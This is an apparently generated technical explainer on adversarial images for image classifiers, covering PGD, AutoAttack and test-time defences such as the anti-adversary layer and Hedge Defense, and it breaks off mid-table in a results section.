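# Defences that nudge an image toward a class the model favours before classifying it, and how adaptive attackers defeat them

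## What an adversarial image is and what it means to nudge one back

An adversarial image is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Most work on the problem is about building a better classifier, mainly by training it on adversarial images. Another family of defences changes the incoming image instead of the classifier. These defences nudge the image toward a class some model favours, using a few small optimisation steps, and then classify the result.

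Both the attacker and the defender change the image using the gradient of a loss with respect to its pixels.

### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

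p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss for an image of true class y is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to y. The loss is near zero when p_y is near one, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss. An attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient the attacker needs:

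∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

Moving an image along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss lowers the true class's logit and raises the others, each in proportion to its current probability. When the true class's probability, p_y, is very close to 1, every term in the gradient is close to zero, and rounding can make the whole gradient exactly zero. An attack that follows the gradient then stalls, even though there may be adversarial images nearby. For one model Croce and Hein tested, an attack on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while a similar attack with a loss that ignores the overall scale of the logits cut it to 41.16%. A defensive nudge that follows the cross-entropy gradient can stall for the same reason.

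### Projected gradient descent, one step at a time

The attack budget, ε_a, limits how much the attacker can change the image. Under a per-pixel budget, each pixel value must stay within ε_a of its value in the clean image x and within the valid range. An image x' within that budget is adversarial if the classifier's top class for it is not the correct class, y.

The usual way to look for one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. (The name says descent, but the attacker climbs the loss.) The attacker starts from a random image inside the budget and repeats one update:

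x_{k+1} = Proj( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) )

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, keeps only its sign for each pixel, and moves each pixel by the step size α in that direction. The sign is enough because a per-pixel budget limits each pixel separately, so the steepest increase in loss comes from moving every pixel by the full step. The attacker then projects the image back into the budget, which for a per-pixel budget means clipping any pixel that has moved outside it to the nearest allowed value.

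As a toy example, suppose a classifier labels three-pixel images, with pixel values from 0 to 255, as either dog or cat. The dog logit is fixed at 0, and the cat logit is −0.10x₁ + 0.05x₂ + 0.15x₃ − 25.5, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the pixel values. The clean image is a cat. The budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 100 | 150 | 200 | 2.00 |
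| Random start | 107 | 147 | 198 | 0.85 |
| Gradient of the loss at the start | +0.030 | −0.015 | −0.045 | |
| Sign | + | − | − | |
| After the step | 109 | 145 | 196 | 0.25 |
| After projection | 108 | 145 | 196 | 0.35 |

The first pixel had moved 9 levels from its clean value, which is over the limit, so projection pulls it back to 108. The other two are still within the limit. The probability of "cat" has fallen from 0.70 at the random start to 0.59. One more update gives (108, 143, 194) and a cat logit of −0.05, so the classifier now labels the image "dog". In this toy example, the gradient's signs never change because the logit is a linear function of the pixels. In a real network, the signs can change as the pixels change, and attackers run tens or hundreds of updates.

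### Adversarial training and the CIFAR-10 yardstick

Mądry and colleagues also turned the attack into a training method. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low on the worst image in each budget:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions. The main test bed was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, with ε_a = 8/255, or 8 levels out of 255. Training with seven PGD steps of 2 levels each produced a network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly after a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images.

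Researchers measure robust accuracy using a particular attack, and a weak attack can miss adversarial images that exist. The measured value is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. This had become a serious problem by 2020, with papers reporting large gains that came from badly tuned attacks. In response, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that users don't need to tune.

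Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size, starting at twice the budget and halving it when progress slows. One maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other maximises a difference between logits, divided by a second difference so that the scale of the logits cancels, and it targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random, guided by the model's scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it.

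AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published papers, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Mądry's network did comparatively well, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, without claiming that it was the strongest possible attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this field.

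On RobustBench, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack at a budget of 8/255. The top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reported 95.76% clean and 74.97% under attack for its own model. Perfect scores are probably out of reach for any defence at this budget, since people in the 2024 study also misclassified many of the adversarial images that its model got wrong.

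The leading models are not typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and robust accuracy of 53.44% across 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Their clean accuracy was about 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture. Adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy, and it also takes a great deal of computation. A defence that recovered even a few points of robust accuracy in a finished model, without retraining, would be worth having.

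### The defender's problem

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) separates static defences, which keep both the input and the weights fixed when an image arrives, from defences that optimise something at that point. Nudging is the second kind. The underlying classifier f, used on its own, is the static model.

The defender receives an image x', which is either a clean image x or x plus an attacker's perturbation of at most ε_a per pixel. The defender does not know x, the true class y, or whether anyone has attacked the image. The defence computes a nudge r = R(x') from x' alone, changing each pixel by at most the defence budget ε_d, and outputs the top class of f(x' + r).

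If the defender knew the true label y, it could easily run PGD in reverse, stepping down the cross-entropy loss for y and projecting onto the budget around x'. The main difficulty with these defences is that they have to use something else in place of y. They also have to apply the same rule to clean images, where a nudge in a bad direction can make a correct classification wrong.

An image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel value, which gives a CIFAR-10 image 3,072 axes, counting the three colours. The images within the attack budget fill a cube around x that extends ε_a in each direction along every axis. Mathematicians call this cube a ball because it contains every point within a fixed distance of x under the per-pixel measure. The attacker's x' lies inside it. The defender has a second ball, of radius ε_d, around x'. If ε_d is at least ε_a, this second ball must contain x,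 since x is never further than ε_a from x' on any axis. The defender can then reach the clean image, and the static model classifies most clean images correctly.

But the defender's ball also contains images as far as ε_a + ε_d from x, which is twice the attacker's range if the budgets are equal. Suppose they are equal and x' sits at a corner of the attacker's cube. On each axis, only half of the defender's range then falls within ε_a of x, so over 3,072 axes only one part in 2^3072 of the defender's ball lies inside the attacker's cube. A random nudge will not land there. Any image that f assigns to class y will do, and such images can also lie outside the cube, but the defence still needs some way to choose a direction.

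In the toy example, the defender receives the image (108, 143, 194), which has a cat logit of −0.05. A full nudge of 8 levels toward "cat" gives (100, 151, 202), almost the clean image, with a cat logit of 2.35. A full nudge toward "dog" gives (116, 135, 186), with a cat logit of −2.45, and leaves the first pixel 16 levels from its clean value, the full ε_a + ε_d. Both nudges are within the budget. The defender's only evidence for choosing between them is the model's slight preference for "dog", and the simplest of these defences, the anti-adversary layer, uses that prediction to choose its direction.

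A defence budget ε_d smaller than the attack budget ε_a can still rescue some images, because an adversarial image may lie only just across the boundary between two classes. How many it rescues depends heavily on the attack. FAB returns images on or very near the boundary, and Croce and Hein left it out of their tests of randomised defences because even a small variation in the classifier would probably stop those images from being misclassified. Almost any disturbance can have the same effect, so success against such images is very weak evidence that a defence works.

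### Who moves last, and who knows what

The defender nudges the image after the attacker submits x', which would be an advantage if the defender could devise a new response to each attack. In practice, the defender fixes the rule R before the attack and applies it to whatever image arrives. An attacker who knows R can therefore run it on every candidate image and keep only one that stays misclassified after the nudge. Formally, the attacker maximises L(f(x' + R(x')), y) instead of L(f(x'), y).

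How well the attacker can do this depends on what they know. A black-box attacker does not have the model's weights, but can compute adversarial images on a different model and hope that they carry over (a transfer attack), or can query the target and watch its confidence scores (a score-based attack) or only its predicted labels (a decision-based attack). A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and any auxiliary models. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive, because the attacker can run PGD on the static model and ignore the nudge. For defences that optimise at test time, Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who has full white-box access and knows about the optimisation, but who does not know the state of the random number generator if the defence is randomised.

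These attackers differ greatly in strength. Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD. Accuracy was 50.0% when the attack was computed on the network itself, 64.2% when the images were transferred from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they were transferred from a copy trained only on clean images. With no attack, it was 87.3%. The target's weights were the same in every test, so a defender could have reported high accuracy by testing only against an attacker who knew little about the network, though a real attacker may learn more.

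An evaluation described as adaptive can also overstate a defence's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which their own authors had evaluated with adaptive attacks. Using existing techniques, they reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below the claimed figures. Often the original evaluation had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This matters for nudging because AutoAttack is automatic. Croce and colleagues state that AutoAttack suits static defences and was not designed for defences that optimise at test time.

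Even a small addition to a static model can make AutoAttack overstate its robustness. MeanSparse is an operator inserted into an already trained network, and RobustBench lists a version built on the 73.71% model. That version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of about a point and a half. When the evaluators attacked it with BPDA, which gets usable gradients past a component that blocks them, the figure fell to 73.10%, slightly worse than the model without the addition. Bunzel still cites the higher figure and calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model at this budget.

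## Nudging toward the class the model already predicts

The easiest substitute for the unknown true class is the model's own prediction. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues use it in their anti-adversary layer, described in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021; published at AAAI 2022). They reason that an attacker lowers the classifier's confidence in the true class by moving an image toward a decision boundary. Their layer moves the image away from the boundary to raise confidence in the predicted class. It sits in front of a trained classifier and needs no training itself.

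Nudging an image toward the class the model already predicts works only while the image is on the correct side of the decision boundary. Once the attacker has pushed it across, the nudge moves it deeper into the wrong class.

### The algorithm

The layer takes a classifier f, the incoming image x', a step size α and a number of steps K, and runs as follows.

1. Set the nudge r to zero.
2. Run f on x' and record the top class, ŷ. This is the pseudo-label, and it stays fixed from here on.
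3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss L(f(x' + r), ŷ) with respect to r.
4. Replace r with r − α · sign(gradient).
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 until the layer has taken K steps.
6. Run f on x' + r and output the result.

Line 4 changes the PGD update in two ways. It subtracts the step, which lowers the loss, and it uses the pseudo-label in place of the true class. The procedure has no projection, so only α and K limit the size of the nudge. In most experiments, Alfarra and colleagues set α to 0.15 and K to 2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Each pixel can then move by up to 0.30, or about 76 levels out of 255, while the attacker may move it by at most 8. The layer uses no randomness. Each prediction takes three forward passes and two backward passes, compared with one forward pass for the static model.

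### The reported gain

Alfarra and colleagues took five CIFAR-10 classifiers that other groups had adversarially trained and published, and put the layer in front of each without changing any weights. They ran AutoAttack on each classifier with and without the layer, using the full test set and an attack budget of 8/255. Each model is named after its training method.

| Model | Clean, static (%) | Clean, with layer (%) | AutoAttack, static (%) | AutoAttack, with layer (%) |
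|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92 | 84.88 | 53.11 | 71.71 |
| ImageNet-Pre | 87.11 | 87.11 | 55.31 | 76.01 |
| MART | 87.50 | 87.50 | 56.75 | 76.76 |
| HYDRA | 88.98 | 88.95 | 57.64 | 76.39 |
| AWP | 88.25 | 88.25 | 60.53 | 79.21 |

The average gain is about 19 points, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Two models for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, gained 10 to 12 points. These are large improvements for two gradient steps. The AWP model's 79.21% would beat the 73.71% of RobustBench's top entry, although the leaderboard excludes models that optimise during inference.

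The results of the individual attacks give reason to doubt the layer's robustness. On the static AWP model, the version of PGD that maximises a difference of logits left 60.53% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left about 66%. Access to the weights thus let the attacker lower accuracy by almost six more points. With the layer in place, the two gradient attacks left 80.65% and 81.47%, Square Attack left about 80.7%, and FAB left 87.06%, barely below the clean accuracy. Access to the weights no longer gave a clear advantage. Against a variant of the layer with a single step, random search did better than either gradient attack. An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less, so this pattern suggests that the gradients had stopped being useful and that a better attack could find more adversarial images.

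### The theorem behind the layer

Alfarra and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on a query attack called SimBA. At each round SimBA picks a random direction, tries a step of size ε both ways, and keeps whichever image has the highest loss. The theorem lets the layer take one step of size (1 − c)ε along the same direction. The layer's step then cancels part of the attacker's, and the attacker advances by only cε. If c is zero or negative, the attacker makes no progress at all. If c lies between 0 and 1, the number of queries in their bound grows by the factor

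G(c) = (ρ/n − βε/2) / ((ρ/n − βεc/2) · c)

Here n is the number of pixel values, β is the upper limit on how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and ρ is how small that gradient must become before the attack counts as finished. G(c) is always greater than 1.

The proof adds the layer's nudge to the attacker's own image at every round, which is not how anyone would use the layer. In practice, the layer computes each query's nudge from zero, so only the attacker's steps accumulate in the image over the rounds.

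The proof also assumes that the model classifies the image correctly, so that the pseudo-label equals the true class. This is reasonable at the start of an attack, but once the image crosses the boundary, the pseudo-label changes and the layer's step points the same way as the attacker's.

### Why true robust accuracy stays the same

Let F(x') be the static model's top class for an image x', and let D(x') be the top class after the nudge. Suppose the nudge never changes the top class, so D(x') = F(x') for every image.

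Let x be a test image with true class y. If some image x' within the attack budget has F(x') ≠ y, then D(x') ≠ y, so the attacker can use the same x' against the defended model. If there is no such image, F and D both output y throughout the budget, and the attacker cannot succeed against either model. Each test image is therefore robust under both models or neither, so true robust accuracy, the share of test images that are robust, is the same for both.

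The proof makes no assumptions about the network, the step size or the gradients. If a label-preserving nudge raises measured robust accuracy, the attack must have missed some adversarial images. Croce and colleagues likewise concluded that any measured gain from the anti-adversary layer must come from obfuscation, because the layer inherits the static model's decision boundary.

Because of the same property, the layer does not reduce clean accuracy, which is its main selling point. Alfarra and colleagues explain that images f classifies correctly stay correct "by construction". Images that f misclassifies also stay misclassified for the same reason.

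### A two-class example

Consider a linear model with two classes. Its margin is the true class's logit minus the other logit, and equals w·x + b. The true class's logit is half the margin, and the other logit is minus half the margin. The absolute values of the weights in w add up to 100, and the clean image has a margin of 2. Assume no pixel reaches the end of its valid range.

The attacker lowers the margin fastest by moving every pixel by the full 8/255 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by 100 × 8/255, or about 3.14, from 2 to −1.14. The static model now misclassifies the image, assigning the true class a probability of 0.24.

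The layer takes the wrong class as the pseudo-label for this image. Each of its two steps moves every pixel by 0.15 against the sign of that pixel's weight and lowers the margin by 15. Together, the steps move the image in the same direction as the attack and more than nine times as far, leaving a final margin of −31.14.

On the clean image the pseudo-label is correct, so the two steps raise the margin from 2 to 32. The table also includes an image from halfway through the attack.

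| Image | Margin, static | Loss, static | Margin after nudge | Loss after nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 | 0.13 | 32.00 | 0 |
| Pixels moved 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 30.43 | 0 |
| Pixels moved 8/255 | −1.14 | 1.42 | −31.14 | 31.14 |

The losses are for the true class, as a computer would usually calculate them in single precision. The static and defended models make the same prediction in every row.

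The nudge also removes any information in the model's confidence. The static model gave the wrong class a probability of 0.76 on the adversarial image, which is low enough that someone might have checked it. After the nudge, the model assigns almost all the probability to one class for both the clean and the adversarial image.

Applying the nudge only when the model is already confident would help little. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) compared error rates with the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. The model made few errors on clean images when entropy was low, but its error rate on images from a PGD attack stayed high even at very low entropy.

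### How the nudge hides adversarial images

In the example, the static model's loss rises steadily from 0.13 to 0.50 to 1.42 as the attacker moves the image. An attacker who compares losses can tell that the halfway image is an improvement on the clean one. With the layer in place, both images have a loss of exactly zero, and the loss stays at zero until the image crosses the boundary, where it jumps to about 30.

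The exact zero comes from rounding. For a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^−m). Single-precision numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10^−7 apart, and e^−32 is about 1.3 × 10^−14, so the computer rounds 1 + e^−32 to 1, whose logarithm is zero. This happens at any margin above about 17, so a nudge that adds 30 to the margin makes the loss zero for every image the static model classifies correctly. Researchers call this loss saturation.

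The gradient doesn't vanish in this example, because single precision can store 10^−14 by itself and loses it only when adding it to a much larger number. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it could still cross the boundary of this linear model.

In a deep network, though, rounding errors can swamp a gradient this small. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive a worst-case bound on this error relative to the useful part of the gradient. The useful part shrinks with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the top class, while the largest rounding error stays at 2^−23 in single precision. If the gradient of the logit gap has size one, the bound is about one part in a million when the gap is 2. When the gap is 32, the possible error is more than nine million times the useful part.

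To fix this, Yu and colleagues divide all the logits by the current gap between the top two, then multiply by a chosen factor, before computing the loss. The attack treats the gap as a constant when computing gradients. With a factor of 1, a gap of 32 becomes 1, and 1 − p rises from about 10^−14 to 0.27. They found that their loss, with a factor chosen from the theory, produced stronger attacks than the standard alternatives on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

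Rounding probably doesn't explain all of the layer's apparent gain. One of the attacks in AutoAttack uses a loss in which the scale of the logits cancels, and it still left the defended AWP model with 81.47% accuracy. Another likely cause is that the attacker measured gradients at the wrong image. The network computes its final scores at the nudged image, which can be 76 levels per pixel away from the image the attacker controls. A deep network's gradient, unlike a linear model's, can be quite different at the two images, and the boundary that matters to the attacker is the one near the image before the nudge.

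### An upper bound mistaken for a lower bound

Alfarra and colleagues consider an attacker who knows about the layer. They rule out EOT, which averages over random runs, because their layer isn't random. They describe a simpler attack, which is to ignore the layer, find an image that fools f, and submit it. The pseudo-label is then wrong, and the layer reinforces it. Any image that fools the static model therefore fools the defended model, so they conclude that the defence's worst-case accuracy is "lower bounded" by the static model's.

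The argument gives an upper bound on the defended model's robust accuracy. Let A_f be the set of adversarial images for the static model f, and A_g the set for the defended model g. If every image that fools f also fools g, then A_f is contained in A_g, so the defended model's robust accuracy is at most that of the static model.

A lower bound would need the reverse, that every image that fools the defended model also fools the static one. This would follow from the paper's explanation of clean accuracy, which is that images f classifies correctly stay correct after the nudge. Together, the two claims imply that the same images fool both models, so their accuracies are equal. Both claims depend on the nudge preserving the label.

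For AWP, AutoAttack run on the static model alone found adversarial images for all but 60.53% of the test set. An attacker can submit those same images to the defended model, and if it gives them the same labels as the static model, its accuracy is also at most 60.53%. The 79.21% figure comes from running AutoAttack on the classifier and layer together, which is a weaker attack. The paper's related-work section nevertheless claims "worst-case robustness improvements under adaptive attacks", which contradicts the paper's own argument.

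Alfarra and colleagues reply that the adaptive attacker is the least realistic one, because commercial services usually keep their models private. If two defences are equal in the worst case, they would choose the one that better resists attackers with less information. This is reasonable, and the layer did raise measured accuracy against attackers who query the model's scores. However, an attacker who receives only labels gets the same answer to every query with or without the layer. Croce and colleagues ran this kind of attack on the AWP model and measured 66.6% accuracy in both cases.

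### When the label does change

The algorithm doesn't guarantee that the predicted label stays the same. Lowering the loss on the pseudo-label is sure to keep the prediction the same only when there are two classes. With three, the probabilities could go from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, which lowers the loss on the first class but switches the prediction to the second. A signed step of 38 levels can also overshoot and raise the loss it was meant to lower.

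The clean accuracies show that this happens occasionally. The TRADES model lost 0.04 percentage points, or a net four images out of 10,000, and one of the CIFAR-100 models lost almost a full point. These net figures undercount the changes, because a correction can cancel an error and a switch from one wrong class to another doesn't affect accuracy. Croce and colleagues also observed label changes, which they describe as rare and attribute to numerical inaccuracies. The changes disappeared when they reduced the layer's step size.

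The earlier proof extends to this case. If the nudge doesn't change the label of any image within the attack budget around a test image, that test image is robust under both models or under neither. So the two models' true robust accuracies differ by at most the share of test images that have a label change within the budget.

Accidental label changes are also more likely to hurt the defence than to help it. A robust test image becomes vulnerable if the nudge causes even one image within the budget to be misclassified, and an adaptive attacker will look for that image. The nudge can make a vulnerable test image robust only by correcting every adversarial image within the budget while leaving the others correctly classified.

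Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, adapted the layer to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Their version moves the image closer to whichever description it already matches best. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that an anti-adversary defence for CLIP raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.00% to 0.32%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, robust accuracy rose from zero to 0.15%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.72% to 54.29%. The nudge was evidently changing labels on ImageNet, and it lowered accuracy on clean images far more than it raised accuracy on attacked ones.

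*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) lists much higher figures for an anti-adversary defence on CLIP: 78.5% on CIFAR-10, against 1.1% with no defence, and 37.1% on ImageNet, against 0.6%. A nudge that preserves the predicted label cannot produce such gains on adversarial images computed against the undefended model. Either the nudge corrected most of the wrong predictions, or the attack was computed through the defence and had the same trouble as AutoAttack. Counting how often the predicted class changes after the nudge would show which happened.

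## Nudging away from every class at once, so that the prediction can change

A nudge can raise true robust accuracy only if it sometimes changes the predicted class. The crudest way to do this is to push the image away from whichever class the model currently favours. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, tested this on TRADES, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that Alfarra and colleagues also used. TRADES classified 8,492 clean test images correctly, and PGD then fooled it on 2,908 of them. A second attack, aimed at the wrong predictions, returned 1,928 of the 2,908 to the correct class. But the same treatment made the model misclassify 2,551 of the 5,584 images that had survived the first attack, so as a defence it would have left fewer images correctly classified.

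Wu and colleagues propose Hedge Defense, which pushes the image away from all the classes at once. They named it after hedge funds, which hold opposing investments to limit risk. The pushes don't cancel out, because the losses for different classes change at different rates as the pixels change. Wu and colleagues expect the loss for the wrong class to rise fastest.

### The algorithm

Hedge Defense takes a classifier f, the incoming image x', a step size α, a number of steps K and a defence budget ε_d.

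1. Add uniform random noise of up to ε_d to each pixel of x'.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss once for each of the C classes, as if each were the true class, and add up the losses.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the sum.
4. Project the image back to within ε_d of x'.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until K steps are done, then output the model's top class.

Wu and colleagues set α to 4/255, K to 20 and ε_d to 8/255, the same as the attack budget. Each prediction takes 21 forward passes and 20 backward passes. Unlike the anti-adversary layer, the procedure has a projection and uses no pseudo-label. It also starts from random noise, so two runs on the same image can give different predictions.

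The summed loss has a simple interpretation. Write p_c for the probability the model gives to class c, and S for the sum −Σ log p_c. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, takes this form when the first distribution u gives every class 1/C:

KL(u‖p) = Σ_c (1/C) log( (1/C) / p_c ) = −log C − (1/C) Σ_c log p_c

Multiplying by C and rearranging gives

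S = C · KL(u‖p) + C log C

The last term is a constant, so raising S is the same as moving the model's output away from the uniform distribution. The paper prints the constant as log C, which does not affect the gradient. Wu and colleagues also ran a version that maximised the divergence directly, and it performed identically.

They suggest that this helps because attacks usually leave the model unsure, so reducing that uncertainty should bring back the more confident predictions typical of clean images. But *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* reports that, across seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, those that raised the loss most also tended to produce the most confident predictions. The defence in that paper therefore first makes the model less certain, to bring the image back toward the decision boundary, and then makes the model more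 certain.

### The argument from a flatter true class

Wu and colleagues' main argument starts from adversarial training, which keeps the true class's loss low throughout the attack budget. They therefore expect that loss to be fairly flat, changing little when the pixels change. Training does not constrain the wrong classes' losses in this way. If the defence attacks every class with the same steps, a steep wrong-class loss should rise more than the flat true-class loss.

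They illustrate this with a model that has a single input x and two classes. The true class is +1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. For positive x, the score for class +1 is k_t·x and the score for class −1 is −k_f·x, with the roles reversed for negative x. The slope for the false class, k_f, is much larger than the slope for the true class, k_t. The learned model has a small error that subtracts ζ(k_t + k_f) from the score for class +1, which shifts the decision boundary from 0 to ζ.

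Suppose k_t is 1, k_f is 5, ζ is 3 and both budgets are 8. A clean image at x = 10 belongs to class +1. The attacker moves it to x = 2, where class +1 scores −16 and class −1 scores −10, so the model misclassifies it. The defence nudges the image in the direction that lowers the sum of the two scores. That sum falls by 4 for each unit that x increases, so the defence moves the image back to x = 10. Class +1 now scores −8 and class −1 scores −50, so the model classifies the image correctly.

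If the slopes are swapped, so that k_t is 5 and k_f is 1, the sum rises with x and the nudge goes left, in the same direction as the attack. It would also move the clean image from 10 to 2, where the model misclassifies it. Wu and colleagues use this case to explain why Hedge Defense sometimes makes a correct prediction wrong.

In the real TRADES network, the false class generally had the steeper loss when Hedge Defense had corrected an error, and the true class did when the defence had spoiled a correct prediction. This fits the paper's explanation, although sorting images by outcome shows only that slope and outcome are correlated.

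Their other evidence, the test on TRADES described above, is much weaker. The second attack changed 2,889 of the 2,908 wrong predictions but only 2,551 of the 5,584 correct ones. Each of the 2,908 adversarial images lies within 8/255 of a clean image that the model classifies correctly. If the second attack had the same budget as the first, a different prediction was within reach for every one of them, regardless of the slopes. There was no such guarantee for the other 5,584 images, on which the first attack had already failed.

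### What softmax does to the argument

The one-dimensional model uses raw class scores, but the real defence uses cross-entropy, which includes a softmax. Softmax probabilities add up to one, so pushing one class down pushes others up. Each of the C losses in S contributes p_c to the gradient with respect to class c's logit, and the loss for class c itself contributes a further −1. The total is

∂S/∂z_c = C·p_c − 1

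Raising S therefore raises the logit of every class with an above-average probability and lowers the rest. The predicted class always has at least average probability, so an "attack on every class" raises its logit even when the prediction is wrong.

With two classes, following the gradient of S can never correct the error. The derivative of S with respect to the leading class's margin is 2p − 1, where p is that class's probability. This is positive, so raising S always widens the margin. In the one-dimensional example, class −1 leads by (k_t + k_f)(ζ − x). Widening this lead with a nudge of 8 moves the image from x = 2 to −6, deeper into the wrong class. The slopes now appear only as a sum, so no choice of k_t and k_f would reverse the direction. Here, Hedge Defense moves the image in the same direction as the anti-adversary layer.

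A two-class model can then change its prediction only if the random start crosses the boundary or a large step overshoots on a curved surface. Random noise is a poor way to cross a boundary in many dimensions. If a linear model's weights all have the same size, uniform noise changes the margin with a standard deviation that is 1/√(3n) of the largest change an attacker can make with the same budget, where n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and the ratio is 1/96. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) derives a similar result for images close to a locally linear boundary.

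In the earlier two-class example, the attacker could lower the margin by 3.14, so with equal-sized weights the noise would typically shift it by about 0.03. That is far too little to correct an adversarial image with a margin of −1.14. But if the attack had stopped at −0.01, about 38% of random starts would land on the correct side, and the gradient steps would then move the image further into the correct class.

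With more than two classes, the gradient can sometimes correct an error. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model assigns the probabilities below to an adversarial image of a cat. The last two columns show how strongly each defence pushes each logit up or down.

| Class | Probability | Anti-adversary layer | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (predicted) | 0.5 | +0.5 | +4 |
| Cat (true) | 0.4 | −0.4 | +3 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.0125 | −0.0125 | −0.875 |

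The anti-adversary layer pushes "dog" up and "cat" down almost as hard, whereas Hedge Defense pushes both up. Suppose a change to the pixels adds 1 to the dog logit and 2 to the cat logit. Its effect on the anti-adversary layer's objective is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the layer moves the other way. Its effect on Hedge Defense's objective is 4 + 6 = +10, so Hedge Defense makes the change. The cat logit gains 1 on the dog logit, which was ahead by only 0.22, so the prediction changes to "cat".

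In this example the nudge strengthens features that cats and dogs share and the other classes lack, and those features happen to support "cat" more than "dog". The formula doesn't use the true class, so the same nudge would have changed a correct prediction to a wrong one if the input had been a clean image of a dog with the same probabilities and gradients.

A true class whose logit changes little as the image changes could help if the nudge lowered most logits together and the true class's logit fell least. When the nudge raises both leading logits, such a class gains less and falls further behind. The nudge also pushes the true class's logit up only if that class has an above-average probability. If the model gave "dog" 0.9 and split the rest evenly among nine other classes, the weights would be +8 for "dog" and about −0.89 for each of the others, including "cat".

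Wu and colleagues also reversed their defence, lowering S instead of raising it, and found that it worked as an attack that needs no label. It cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 94.78% to 21.06%, and a TRADES-trained classifier's from 84.92% to 79.97%. They take this as a sign that raising S adds robustness. But they started from clean images, most of which the models classified correctly, and moving those toward uncertainty brings them closer to a decision boundary. A defender would want an image already on the wrong side to move toward the boundary.

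### The reported gains

The algebra allows real corrections but doesn't make them likely, so the case for Hedge Defense depends on measurements. Wu and colleagues used nine attacks with a budget of 8/255. They computed every attack on the static model, then passed the images to the defence. For a worst-case figure, they counted an image as broken if any of the nine attacks broke it. As a control, they replaced the whole nudge with random noise.

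The table gives most of their results, as percentages, for the strongest CIFAR-10 model they tested. C&W is a gradient attack that directly raises the largest wrong logit and lowers the true one. DeepFool is a forerunner of FAB. RayS is a decision-based attack.

| Attack | Static model | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 91.10 | 90.82 | 90.62 |
| PGD | 69.16 | 69.34 | 71.43 |
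| C&W | 67.48 | 71.35 | 78.42 |
| DeepFool | 71.23 | 75.65 | 79.64 |
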